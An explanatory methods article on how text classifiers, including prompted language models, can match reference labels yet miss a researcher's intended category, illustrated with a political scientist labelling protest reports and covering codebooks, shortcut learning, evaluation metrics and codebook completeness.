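# When a text classifier matches the labels but not the researcher's meaning, and how to detect it

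## What the model is trained to do and what the researcher wants to know

Text classification sorts documents into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter does this with email. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, also gives the examples of sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable and identifying who wrote a text. Social scientists use text classification to turn text into data. A newspaper archive may hold far more reports than anyone can read, so a program labels each report and the researcher counts or correlates the labels.

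*What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) uses the example of a political scientist who wants to know whether protests reduce votes for the government in a semi-autocratic country. Her hypothesis is that large, public, peaceful protests make it seem less risky for other people to express opposition, so the incumbent should lose votes in regions that had them. To test this, she collects news reports and needs each one labeled "protest" or "not protest".

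She also needs the label to have a particular meaning. The *category* is the class of events she has in mind, as she defines it, and the *label* is the mark that a person or a program puts on a report to assign it to that category. Because her hypothesis concerns peaceful gatherings, a report of a crowd smashing shop windows should stay out of the category, even though many newspapers would call the event a protest. Whether the labels match her definition depends largely on how the classifier learned to assign them.

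### Three kinds of classifier

A supervised model trained from scratch begins with no information about language. The researcher writes a *codebook*, which defines the category, sets rules for what to include and exclude, and gives examples. Coders use it to label a sample of reports by hand, and the labeled sample becomes the training set. In logistic regression, one of the simpler versions, the program converts each report into numbers (such as word counts), multiplies each number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the report belongs under "protest".

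A *fine-tuned classifier* starts with the weights of a language model already trained on a large body of text, such as Google's BERT. In the usual method, as Jurafsky and Martin describe it, the researcher adds a small classification layer and trains it on the labelled examples, while the original weights stay frozen or change slightly.

Both kinds of training minimize the same quantity:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

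Here x_i is the text of the i-th report in the training set, y_i is the label a coder gave it, n is the number of reports, and θ stands for the weights. p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the model assigns to the coder's label. The loss L is small when the model puts high probability on the labels the coders chose. Suppose the model gives a report a 0.70 probability of being a protest. If the coder marked it "protest", the report adds −log 0.70, about 0.36, to the sum, and training pushes the weights toward a higher probability of "protest". If the coder marked the same report "not protest", it adds −log 0.30, about 1.2, and training pushes the weights toward a lower probability of "protest".

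The political scientist's definition does not appear in the formula. It can affect the model only through the labels y_i, by changing how the coders labeled the sampled reports. Suppose a second researcher, unlike the first, counts riots as protests. If the training sample contains no riots, careful coders will produce the same labels for both researchers, and both training runs will minimize the same loss. That loss does not specify how to classify riots in the full archive.

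Researchers can include the codebook in the training data. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) fine-tuned large language models (LLMs) on triples of codebook, document and label instead of the usual pairs of document and label, so the definition was part of the input. But they computed the loss only on the words of the label, and every training example within a dataset had the same codebook, so a model could in principle reach a low loss without using the definition.

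A *prompted classifier* does away with the labelled training set. The researcher gives an LLM an instruction, a definition if there is one, and the report, and takes the answer as the label. The model has of course had training, just not for this. The 2026 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* sets out four stages:

- In pretraining, the model predicts the next word, over and over, across billions of words drawn largely from the web.
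- Instruction tuning continues with the same kind of prediction on a collection of instructions and suitable responses. Some of these may be labelling tasks, such as marking the sentiment of a sentence.
- Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and trains the model towards the chosen one.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that have a checkable answer, such as those in mathematics.

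None of these involves the political scientist's category. The model outputs "protest" because that word is a probable continuation of the prompt, and its probability depends largely on how other writers have used the word. Halterman and Keith warn in *Codebook LLMs* that the labels may therefore follow the general idea of a protest instead of the researcher's definition. This can happen when the researcher supplies only the word, or when the model gives the supplied definition too little weight.

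### From a word to a finding

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, gave political scientists terms for four levels, ordered from a word's broad meaning down to the data. The *background concept* is the loose set of meanings that a word such as "protest" has in ordinary use. The researcher chooses one specific meaning for a given study, which is the *systematized concept*. The third level is indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores.

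For text classification, Halterman and Keith use a shorter chain and add a step at the end. It runs from the background concept to the systematized concept, as stated in the codebook, then to the labels, and finally to a *downstream estimate*, which is a proportion, difference or regression coefficient that the researcher computes from the labels. In the example, the chain starts with the English word "protest". A written definition narrows the word to peaceful public gatherings, a model uses the definition to label each report, and the political scientist uses the labels to estimate a coefficient relating protests to votes. The political scientist's question is about the coefficient alone, and every earlier step can distort it.

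Adcock and Collier judge a measurement against the systematized concept and treat disputes about the background concept separately. A colleague who counts riots as protests disagrees with the political scientist about the concept, but that doesn't make her labels less valid, provided they follow the definition she chose. Published codebooks differ on whether to count riots, strikes and hunger strikes.

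Labels can be wrong for two reasons. A *conceptualization error* occurs when the researcher turns the background concept into a codebook that does not fully state what she means. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, an expert who applies it flawlessly may still label a riot "protest". A *scoring error* occurs when a coder or model misapplies the codebook, for example by labeling a riot "protest" when the codebook plainly excludes riots. Both errors can produce the same label, but a more accurate model can reduce only scoring errors. Halterman and Keith showed this with simulated data in which peaceful protest had a positive effect on the outcome and violent events had a negative one. When the codebook left out violence, their estimate of the effect of protest stayed biased no matter how low they set the simulated model's error rate.

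Halterman and Keith acknowledge that this division of errors assumes a complete codebook determines one right label for every document. The division doesn't cover reports that careful readers could reasonably interpret either way.

The *reference labels*, the human labels against which a researcher scores a model, occupy the same place on the chain as the model's own labels and are subject to the same errors, such as when a coder misreads a report. For *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith reread samples of documents that the small open model Mistral-7B had labelled, and judged the human label wrong in 4, 8 and 10 per cent of cases across three political science datasets. These samples show that faulty reference labels occur in professionally coded data, but they are too small to estimate reliably how often (the 4 per cent is one document out of 24).

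Coders who apply their instructions perfectly can also produce faulty reference labels if the instructions are incomplete. Halterman and Keith describe how a researcher can easily cause this by refining the definition in the prompt and giving the model the full text, while leaving the human experts with an older, less detailed codebook. The model may then label a riot correctly when the experts do not, but the researcher will count the disagreement as the model's mistake.

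### Reliability and construct validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same labels. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the labels measure the concept they are meant to measure. A program that labels a report "protest" whenever the word "protest" occurs in it is perfectly reliable, because anyone who runs it on the same archive will get the same labels. But its validity is poor, because it will label a report of an ambassador lodging a formal protest over fishing rights and miss a report of thousands marching on parliament if the journalist wrote "demonstration" throughout. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) cites keyword counting as a procedure that is trivial to replicate but usually sacrifices validity.

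LLMs can also be highly repeatable. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) had an LLM score a set of consultation submissions five times. The intraclass correlation between runs, where 1 means perfect consistency, was between 0.994 and 0.996. As the paper points out, this consistency doesn't establish what the scores measure. For example, scores for whether a submission mentions AI safety may not capture how worried its author is about AI safety. If the model consistently misreads a submission, all five runs will contain the same error, so their agreement can't reveal it.

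Researchers usually check human coders by measuring agreement between different people, and there are statistics that account for agreement by chance. Checking one person against their own earlier labels is much rarer, and very few of the practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) reported doing it. Neither check is enough to establish validity, which requires other kinds of evidence. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a paper on LLM ratings of survey text, takes it as settled that LLMs can label text reliably, but treats what those labels measure as an open question.

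In the reverse case, methodologists disagree about whether unreliable labels can still be valid. Adcock and Collier report two views. Some methodologists hold that only systematic error makes a measurement invalid, so labels with many random errors can still be right on average. Others hold that too much random error also makes a measurement invalid, so labels must be reliable to be valid. Adcock and Collier do not choose between these views, but they focus on systematic error. That is also the greater worry for the political scientist, because if a model labels most riots as protests, its errors will not average out over a larger archive.

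### Scoring a model against reference labels

Researchers usually report how well a model reproduces the reference labels. Suppose the political scientist sets aside 1,000 reports, and her coders mark 100 of them as protests. She runs the classifier on the same reports and cross-tabulates the two sets of labels. The result is a *confusion matrix*:

| | Coders: protest | Coders: not protest | Total |
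|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: protest** | 50 (true positives) | 20 (false alarms) | 70 |
| **Model: not protest** | 50 (misses) | 880 (true negatives) | 930 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all reports on which model and coders agree. Here it is (50 + 880) / 1,000, or 93 per cent. This is less impressive than it looks, because a program that labels every report "not protest" would agree with the coders on 900 reports and so reach 90 per cent without finding a single protest. The rarer the category, the more accurate such a program is. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a company is looking for the 100 posts about its pies among a million, and a program that finds none of them is 99.99 per cent accurate.

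Two other measures avoid the problem by leaving out the true negatives. *Precision* is the share of the model's "protest" labels that the coders confirm, which is 50 / 70, or 0.71. *Recall* is the share of the coders' protests that the model finds, which is 50 / 100, or 0.50, so the classifier misses half the protests in the sample despite its 93 per cent accuracy.

*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

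F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.71 × 0.50 / (0.71 + 0.50) ≈ 0.59

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two values than the ordinary average (0.61 here) is, so excellent precision cannot make up for very poor recall. F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, which may not suit the study.

All four measures treat the coders' labels as correct. Suppose the codebook didn't mention violence, and 20 of the 100 reports that the coders marked as protests describe riots. A model that copies the coders exactly will score 100 per cent accuracy and an F1 of 1, but a fifth of the events it passes on to the political scientist will be riots, which she meant to exclude. Another model finds the 80 peaceful protests and leaves out the riots, as she wants. Its accuracy is 98 per cent and its recall is 0.80, so she would pick the first model if she went by these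 figures.

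## Why a model can match the labels and miss the category

Suppose the political scientist corrects her codebook to exclude riots, and her coders apply it without error. Every label in her training set now matches her definition, but the classifier may still learn something else. Training lowers the loss, and any feature that helps predict the labels will lower it, even if it has nothing to do with what she means by a protest.

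### A rule that beats the definition

Her training set has 1,000 reports, of which 100 describe protests. The word "march" or "rally" appears in 90 of those 100 and in 30 of the other 900. A rule that labels a report "protest" whenever it contains either word misses 10 protests and mislabels 30 other reports, so it is 96 per cent accurate.

Another rule applies her definition and looks for a large, public, peaceful gathering. Recognizing one in a journalist's prose is harder than spotting a word, and this rule gets 8 per cent of the reports wrong.

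The two rules rank in the same order by loss. Of the 120 reports that contain the words, 90 are protests, so the word rule's loss is lowest when it gives all 120 a probability of 0.75. Of the other 880 reports, 10 are protests, so each of the 880 gets about 0.01. The word rule's average loss is then 0.12. The definition rule's is 0.16 if it errs equally often on protests and on other reports, so training favours the word rule.

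She then runs both rules on a second archive, which includes the sports and business pages. Here the words appear in 300 of the 900 reports that are not about protests. Tennis players and share prices "rally", and her software converts all text to lower case, so the month of March becomes "march".

| | Loss, first archive | F1, first archive | Accuracy, first archive | Accuracy, second archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
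| **Word rule** | 0.12 | 0.82 | 96% | 69% |
| **Definition rule** | 0.16 | 0.70 | 92% | 92% |

The word rule now makes 310 errors. The definition rule performs as well as before, assuming the new reports are no harder to read. The usual scores on the first archive would have given her no reason to prefer the definition rule.

The words are a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not part of what the category means. A real classifier can weigh both the words and the definition, and here it would do better with both. But it has to learn the definition from the same labels, and once the words account for most of them, few errors remain to change its weights. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) note in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that cross-entropy, the loss used here, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

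"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy experiment in which a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures well when they kept this arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when the arrangement changed, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have worked on the pictures that kept the original arrangement.

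This is why testing a classifier on reports held back from the same archive can't expose a shortcut. The word "rally" predicts protests equally well in the training and test reports. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals.

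### Early evidence from sentence pairs

Much of the early evidence on text comes from natural language inference. In this task, the classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Crowd workers helped build two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by reading a premise and writing one hypothesis for each label.

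Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. There is no inference to make without the premise, yet the classifier labelled 67 per cent of SNLI and about 53 per cent of MultiNLI correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have got about 35 per cent. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the labels. Many used a negation such as "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction quickly. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, with an added purpose or cause, and entailed ones tended to be short and vague. Some of these habits may come from the workers' guidelines, which included an example where two dogs in a field became "animals outdoors".

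Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading models that read both sentences. The best scored 93 per cent on the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 73 per cent on the pairs it had got wrong. The pairs it got wrong may also be harder in other ways, so the clues may not explain the whole gap.

The political scientist's coders do not write the news reports they label, so her data lacks this source of clues, though reporters' own writing habits may leave others. A researcher who asks an LLM to write extra training examples brings the problem back. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well on pairs written by LLMs.

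A model does not necessarily use a clue just because it is in the data. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed a test for one suspected shortcut, the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. In the MultiNLI training set, they counted 2,158 examples that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it. Another shortcut, based on negation, could account for 133 of the 261. They argue that if a heuristic often gives the right output, minimizing the loss does little to make a model learn anything better.

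Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. In every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but in half of them the premise does not entail it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". The four models they tested had all done well on MultiNLI, but they mostly scored below 10 per cent on the half of HANS where the rule fails, where random guessing would score 50. BERT scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI but got every pair wrong in which the subject and object trade places. Three expert annotators averaged 97 per cent on a sample of HANS. Crowd workers scored only 76 per cent, but they erred about equally often on both halves, so they were probably not following the overlap rule.

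McCoy and colleagues doubt that BERT lacked the ability, since other tests had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. Training on the MultiNLI labels did little to make it use that ability. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, an increase of about 8 per cent, BERT did very well on HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of the missing types but scored zero on at least one, apparently because it had learned a new shortcut about passive sentences from the added examples. Counter-examples therefore work most reliably against shortcuts that the researcher has already thought of.

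### What newer models do

These fine-tuned models still take the same shortcuts. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7 per cent of HANS pairs, about twice as often as they should. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for shortcuts. An LLM proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text contains the pattern. If a pattern correlates with a label, an LLM edits it out of a text without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's probability for that label then drops, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

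BERT relied on nine of ten patterns found in MultiNLI, while RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. BERT scored 52 per cent on HANS overall and RoBERTa scored 74, so the extra pretraining evidently helped. It did not help on a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava divided these comments into 16 groups by label and the demographic identity mentioned. BERT was 92.6 per cent accurate on average but only 59 per cent accurate in its worst group, compared with 56 per cent for RoBERTa in its worst group.

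Their method also helps avoid mistaking every predictive pattern for a shortcut. One pattern ("always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis) raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model relied on it. In film reviews, words of praise predict the label "positive", but they are hardly a shortcut, because the category is about praise. When the edits removed such words and kept the opinion, BERT's predictions barely changed.

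The evidence for large language models is more mixed, and much of it comes from reasoning questions, not from sorting documents. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, a word-overlap rule answers 71.8 per cent of the questions correctly. On the questions where that rule can't help, OpenAI's GPT-4o loses 10.5 points of accuracy and the much stronger GPT-5.5 loses 5.6. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) replaced the meaningful nouns in questions about cause and effect with placeholders, such as X1 for "smoking" and X2 for "cancer". The questions still supplied all the probabilities needed for the answer, but nine large open-weight models from 2024 to 2026 lost an average of 6.7 points on questions about the effect of an intervention. More capable models seem to rely less on surface cues but still rely on them to some extent.

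*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) comes closer to the political scientist's task. They had an LLM read hospital discharge summaries and answer whether the patient had a given disease, for 16 diseases where they consider gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. Then they changed a single gender word and asked again. The answer changed in 9.7 per cent of cases for the least affected disease and 53.5 per cent for the most affected, hypertension. When they told the model to rely only on clinical findings, more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The models they tested are small by current standards (7 to 8 billion parameters), so the effect may not be the same size in the best models.

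### Prompted classifiers start with a meaning

The models that read the discharge summaries weren't trained on the labels, so they can't have learned the gender cue from them. A prompted classifier departs from the researcher's meaning for a different reason. It applies the ordinary usage of the prompt's word "protest", learned in pretraining, which often includes riots.

A few labelled examples in the prompt may not correct this. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested how much the labels on such examples matter. They evaluated six language models, the largest being GPT-3, on up to 26 datasets, typically with 16 examples in the prompt. In one condition the examples had their correct labels, and in another each had a label drawn at random.

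The random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, less than other changes did. Taking the example texts from an unrelated source usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as label names lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly from the text. The examples helped mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which labels were available and how to format the answer. The models had already largely learned from pretraining which label belonged to which text.

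Random labels, however, contain no rival rule to learn. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, supplied one by consistently swapping the labels, so that positive reviews were labelled negative and negative reviews positive. With eight swapped examples, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 90 per cent accuracy on film reviews to 47. It followed the ordinary meaning about half the time and the swapped meaning the other half, which is no better than chance. The other small models behaved similarly. Krishna Kumar cites earlier work in which much larger models did adopt swapped labels, so models differ in how strongly they favour the usual meaning.

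Researchers usually want to narrow or broaden a word's meaning somewhat, and seldom to reverse it. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) studied such narrower and broader meanings. Its main example is toxicity, which some datasets restrict to attacks on people for their race, religion or gender and others extend to any disruptive behaviour in an online game. Nine LLMs labelled 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. Given only the category's name, they matched the dataset's labels 80.3 per cent of the time on average. They matched 82.0 per cent of the time with the dataset's own definition and 80.0 per cent with definitions from other datasets.

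Casanova and colleagues also found that adding definitions, examples and automatic prompt tuning corrected 34.8 per cent of the errors a model made when it had only the category's name. These additions corrected 20.8 per cent of the errors for which the model had reported a confidence above 90 out of 100.

LLMs do respond to definitions. Narrow definitions lowered the share of texts labelled toxic by 7 to 12 points, and broad ones raised it by 9 to 13. Average accuracy hides these shifts because changing the definition corrects some labels and makes others wrong. Some uncorrected errors are also not the model's fault, since reference labels can be wrong and may not closely follow the dataset's stated definition. For instance, one of the borrowed definitions, for hate speech, scored slightly higher (82.6 per cent) than the right ones. The results suggest that a definition adjusts a concept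 the model already has rather than giving it a new one.

A further measurement fits this reading. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain the category in its own words and scored how closely the explanation resembled the dataset's definition. On the same dataset, models with closer explanations tended to label more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset). Models that could reproduce more of the dataset's text from memory did not tend to be more accurate. This is only a correlation, and all nine models date from early 2025 or before. Newer evidence also supports this reading, at least for open models. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) attached definitions to the wrong label names. The models' labels fitted the original pairing more often than the new one, though on two of the three datasets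 most fitted neither. Fine-tuning raised agreement with the original pairing.

The model's average reported confidence stayed between 85 and 91 per cent whether the definition was right or wrong, so it gives the researcher no warning. Pita (2026) argues in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* that agreement with human coders also cannot separate a model that detects the concept from one that uses a stand-in for it. Pita cautions that the experiments by McCoy and Min used simple language tasks. They show that the mechanism exists, but not how often it operates when LLMs code something like moral appeals.

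### When a shortcut does no harm

For some purposes, if 96 per cent of a model's labels are correct, a researcher needn't care whether it found the protests through her definition or through the word "rally". For example, a classifier that picks out reports for an assistant to read can use any cue, as long as it finds the protests.

The objection holds if she stays within the archive from which she drew her test reports, because she measured the link between the words and the protests there. But that link can change within a single archive. If the archive covers thirty years, reporters changed their vocabulary halfway through, and her sample comes from the last five years, she hasn't measured the link in reports written before the change.

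She also has to limit the labels to the use she tested them for. Suppose a colleague borrows them to study whether state-owned newspapers avoid the word "rally" when they report on protests. The labels are useless for this question, even though the archive and the accuracy haven't changed, because the classifier identified protests partly by that word.

Finally, the remaining errors must be unrelated to the variables in her study. Errors unrelated to votes will usually make the relation between protests and votes look weaker than it is. But a classifier that is 96 per cent accurate could still miss protests mainly in regions where the incumbent does well, if newspapers there write "gathering" where others write "rally". Protests would then seem to cluster where the incumbent does badly, and the political scientist would find support for her hypothesis even if protests had no effect on votes.

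## Writing down what the category means

An audit compares labels with a meaning, so the political scientist has to state her meaning before she can check anything. In their paper on protests, Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of definition:

- A *bare label* is only the category's name, as in the prompt "Is this a protest?"
- A *dictionary entry* adds a general-purpose definition. WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, defines a protest as a public and often organized "manifestation of dissent".
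- A *stipulative definition* gives the word a new meaning for one project. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), for instance, counts an in-person public demonstration of three or more people who do not engage in violence, though others may use violence against them.

The dictionary definition, a public manifestation of dissent, would not help her much because it covers both a riot and one man on hunger strike outside a ministry. Lexicographers write definitions to serve many uses. She needs a stipulative definition, which puts the systematized concept into words for her one use.

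### Four definitions of protest

She could borrow one from an existing project. Halterman and Keith compared four. ACLED is a widely used hand-coded dataset on violence and protest. Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) was a programme for extracting events from text, CAMEO is a coding scheme behind several machine-coded event datasets, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) records protests in the United States. An earlier draft of their paper sets out the differences, of which these matter most to her:

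| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violence by protesters** | Included | Excluded | Included as a subclass | Included |
| **Minimum size** | "A large number" | Three people | None | None |
| **Labour strikes** | Included | Excluded, unless a demonstration accompanies them | Included as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| **Rallies for a policy** | Not mentioned | Excluded | Coded as "diplomatic cooperation" | Coded as "rally" |

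Halterman and Keith give a sentence whose correct label depends on the codebook: "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses". Under ACLED it is not a protest, because the participants are violent. Under CAMEO it is a protest, in the subclass for violent protests and riots. CCC also allows violence and sets no minimum size, but the crowd must be angry at someone nearby or at a recent event. The businesses are the obvious target, so a coder using CCC would probably label the sentence a protest. ACE includes riots but requires a large number of people who have come together to protest or to demand official action. The sentence doesn't give the group's size or aims, so a coder using ACE would have to read the rest of the report.

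Each project had its own purpose, so none of these definitions is more accurate than the others. ACLED's comes closest to fitting the political scientist's hypothesis because it excludes violence by protesters, but it would count three people with a banner, who are unlikely to embolden anyone. It also includes peaceful marches that the police attack, and those attacks might make opposition look more dangerous. And it leaves out rallies in favour of a policy, so a huge rally for electoral reform could drop out of her data even though it is the kind of event she has in mind. She will have to settle each of these points herself.

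### The questions human coders ask

Before LLMs, coders' questions usually made researchers settle such points. In a pilot round, a coder would read a report of a factory walkout and ask whether strikes count. Another would ask how many people have to be present. The researcher had to decide in order to answer, and could then add the decision to the codebook.

A prompted classifier will label the factory walkout even if nobody has decided whether strikes count. Halterman and Keith call this *silent failure*. The labels look plausible, and nothing in the output alerts the researcher to the missing decision. The usual prompts make this more likely because they don't allow the output to include a question. In *Codebook LLMs*, for example, Halterman and Keith told the model to write the name of the best-fitting label "with no other text".

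Researchers sometimes leave out the definition. Halterman and Keith cite a study by Brandt and colleagues (2024), who gave LLMs a list of event labels without definitions, and one by Ziems and colleagues (2024), who left most definitions out of their prompts in tests on 25 social science benchmarks. The earlier draft of Halterman and Keith's paper also cites a study that Halterman himself led, on police inaction during communal violence in India. In that study, the researchers asked a model "Did police fail to act or not intervene?" without defining intervention. These examples don't show how common the practice is.

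An LLM can also help with drafting, such as by proposing borderline cases for the researcher to rule on. Halterman and Keith think this saves time, but they warn that testing how well it works requires expert labels for several versions of the codebook. Nobody yet knows whether the LLM's help leaves researchers overconfident that their codebook is complete. Nakamura and colleagues recommend first applying the draft by hand to a small random sample of texts, which is simpler. The political scientist would then find the factory walkout herself.

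### What one omission does to the estimate

Halterman and Keith's simulation, mentioned earlier, shows how a missing rule can carry through to a finding. They generated numbers in place of news reports, and no actual LLM took part. Each of 10,000 simulated documents describes a peaceful protest (D = 1), a violent event (V = 1) or neither. The outcome, which stands for something like the vote against the incumbent, is

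Z = β₀ + 1·D − 5·V + β₂·X + ε

Here X is a background variable, such as the vote share in the previous election, and ε is random noise. The true effect is therefore 1 for a peaceful protest and −5 for a violent event.

An expert with a complete codebook labels a document "protest" exactly when D = 1. If the codebook doesn't mention violence, the expert also uses the label when V = 1. The simulated model receives the same codebook and gives the same labels as the expert, except for a random share that it gets wrong. Halterman and Keith varied that share from 20 per cent to zero.

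They then combined 1,000 expert labels with the 10,000 model labels through design-based supervised learning, a statistical method that uses expert labels to correct an estimate for the model's errors. They ran the simulation 250 times. With the complete codebook, the estimates centred on the true effect and became more precise as the model's error rate fell. With the incomplete codebook, they stayed biased despite the correction, even when the model made no errors.

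A short calculation shows why. From the probabilities that Halterman and Keith used, about 14.4 per cent of the documents describe peaceful protests and 5 per cent describe violent events. Under the incomplete codebook both kinds get the label "protest", so 25.7 per cent of the labelled protests are violent. The corrected estimate approaches the average effect of everything with that label:

0.743 × 1 + 0.257 × (−5) ≈ −0.54

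The model's error rate is not part of this sum. The correction moves the estimate to the value the expert's labels would give, and those labels include the riots.

The −5 is probably a misprint. It implies a negative estimate, but the axis of Halterman and Keith's plot runs only from about 0.6 to 1.2. An effect of −0.5 would give an estimate of 0.61, which fits the plot much better. The estimate is clearly wrong with either value, though only −5 would reverse its sign.

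The same calculation shows which omissions matter, because the bias depends on how common the wrongly included events are and how much their effect differs. If only 1 per cent of the labelled protests were violent, the estimate would be 0.94 even with an effect of −5. If riots moved votes exactly as marches do, including them wouldn't bias this estimate at all. The simulation's values were chosen to be fairly realistic, but the political scientist can't use them to work out how large the bias would be in her own archive.

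### Two assumptions behind the argument

Halterman and Keith's argument depends on assuming that a complete codebook determines one right label for every text, and that there is an expert who applies any codebook they receive without error.

Nakamura and colleagues reject the first assumption. They argue that readers bring meaning to a text, so two careful coders can read the same passage differently without either being wrong. New borderline cases also keep appearing as an archive grows, and in their view any usable, valid codebook leaves some ambiguity. The second assumption is optimistic too, since Halterman and Keith found wrong human labels when they reread documents for *Codebook LLMs*.

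Both assumptions make the correction look better than it would be in practice. Without them, the expert labels used for the correction would contain errors, so the estimates from the complete codebook would be less trustworthy. The incomplete codebook gave biased estimates even with a perfect expert, so dropping the assumptions would not fix that bias.

The political scientist could label the 1,000 reports herself without writing down a definition. The model would get only the word "protest", and the correction would move the estimate towards the meaning in her head. Halterman and Keith list the result as unbiased in their table of approaches but call it biased in the accompanying text. By the logic of the simulation, the table is right, provided that she applies the same unwritten rule to every report. But nobody else could check that she did or repeat her work, and she would have no text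 to consult if her idea of a protest shifted while she was labelling.

### The parts of a codebook entry

*Codebook LLMs*, by Halterman and Keith, rewrites three existing codebooks in a format that both people and models can read. Each entry has a label, which is the exact word to return, and a definition, usually one sentence long. A clarification adds rules for what belongs in the class, and a negative clarification lists what does not. Positive and negative examples, with explanations, are optional. The table shows their entry for "riot" from BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, next to an entry that the political scientist might write.

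| | BFRS: riot | Political scientist: protest |
|---|---|---|
| **Label** | RIOT | PROTEST |
| **Definition** | A violent clash between sizeable groups, or an informal crowd that turns violent | A peaceful public gathering of at least 50 people against the national government |
| **Clarification** | Neither side can be a state force, unless police are involved in two or more clashes around one event | Include gatherings that the police attack, and rallies for reforms that the government opposes |
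| **Negative clarification** | Students against the police are a "violent political demonstration" | Exclude strikes without a public gathering, and formal protests by diplomats |
| **Positive example** | Members of two rival student federations clash, and five suffer bullet wounds | Thousands march on parliament to demand fair elections |
| **Negative example** | A mob beats police officers who raided a gambling den | A group of youths smashes shop windows |

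Dividing a codebook entry into separate parts lets a researcher remove one at a time and see whether the model's labels change, but it does not guarantee that the entry is consistent. The BFRS codebook classes the gambling-den mob as a "violent political demonstration", which it defines as crowds mobilizing in response to a political event, though a gambling raid is hardly a political event. The entry for violent political demonstrations also has a negative example, in which rivals attack two brothers over a land dispute. The codebook classes this as a riot, even though two brothers are not the sizeable group that its definition of a riot requires. A coder who meets a similar report has to guess whether to follow the definition or the example.

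What an entry covers also depends on the other entries in the codebook. Halterman and Keith point out that a model given only the entry for "assassination" might apply it to a drone strike, even though the codebook has a separate class for drone assassinations. In preliminary experiments, they found no gain in accuracy from asking about one class at a time, so they put the whole codebook in the prompt. The BFRS codebook is about 1,600 words long and has 12 classes.

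Each added rule may remove a conceptualization error, but LLMs can lose accuracy as their input grows, so a very detailed codebook might cause more scoring errors. Halterman and Keith raise this possibility but did not test it in their simulation. This risk gives the political scientist a reason to leave out rules for cases that are both rare in her archive and unlikely to affect her estimate.

### When a codebook is complete enough

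No codebook can cover every case, so a researcher needs a way to decide when to stop. Halterman and Keith propose two tests and concede that neither is sufficient.

One test is consensus among specialists. A codebook passes if it covers every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant to membership of the category and that might affect the downstream estimate. For protests, these would include violence, size, location and the other aspects on which the four codebooks differ. For civil wars, they would include the minimum number of battle deaths a year and whether anti-colonial wars count. However, specialists may disagree about what is relevant, and the test can't detect the omission of an aspect that none of them has thought of.

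The other test is whether two experts, working independently and using only the codebook, assign nearly the same labels. Halterman and Keith argue that this test is weak because it assumes unambiguous texts and careful experts, and real texts and experts rarely meet those assumptions. When the experts disagree, the cause may be an ambiguous report or a careless reading rather than a gap in the codebook.

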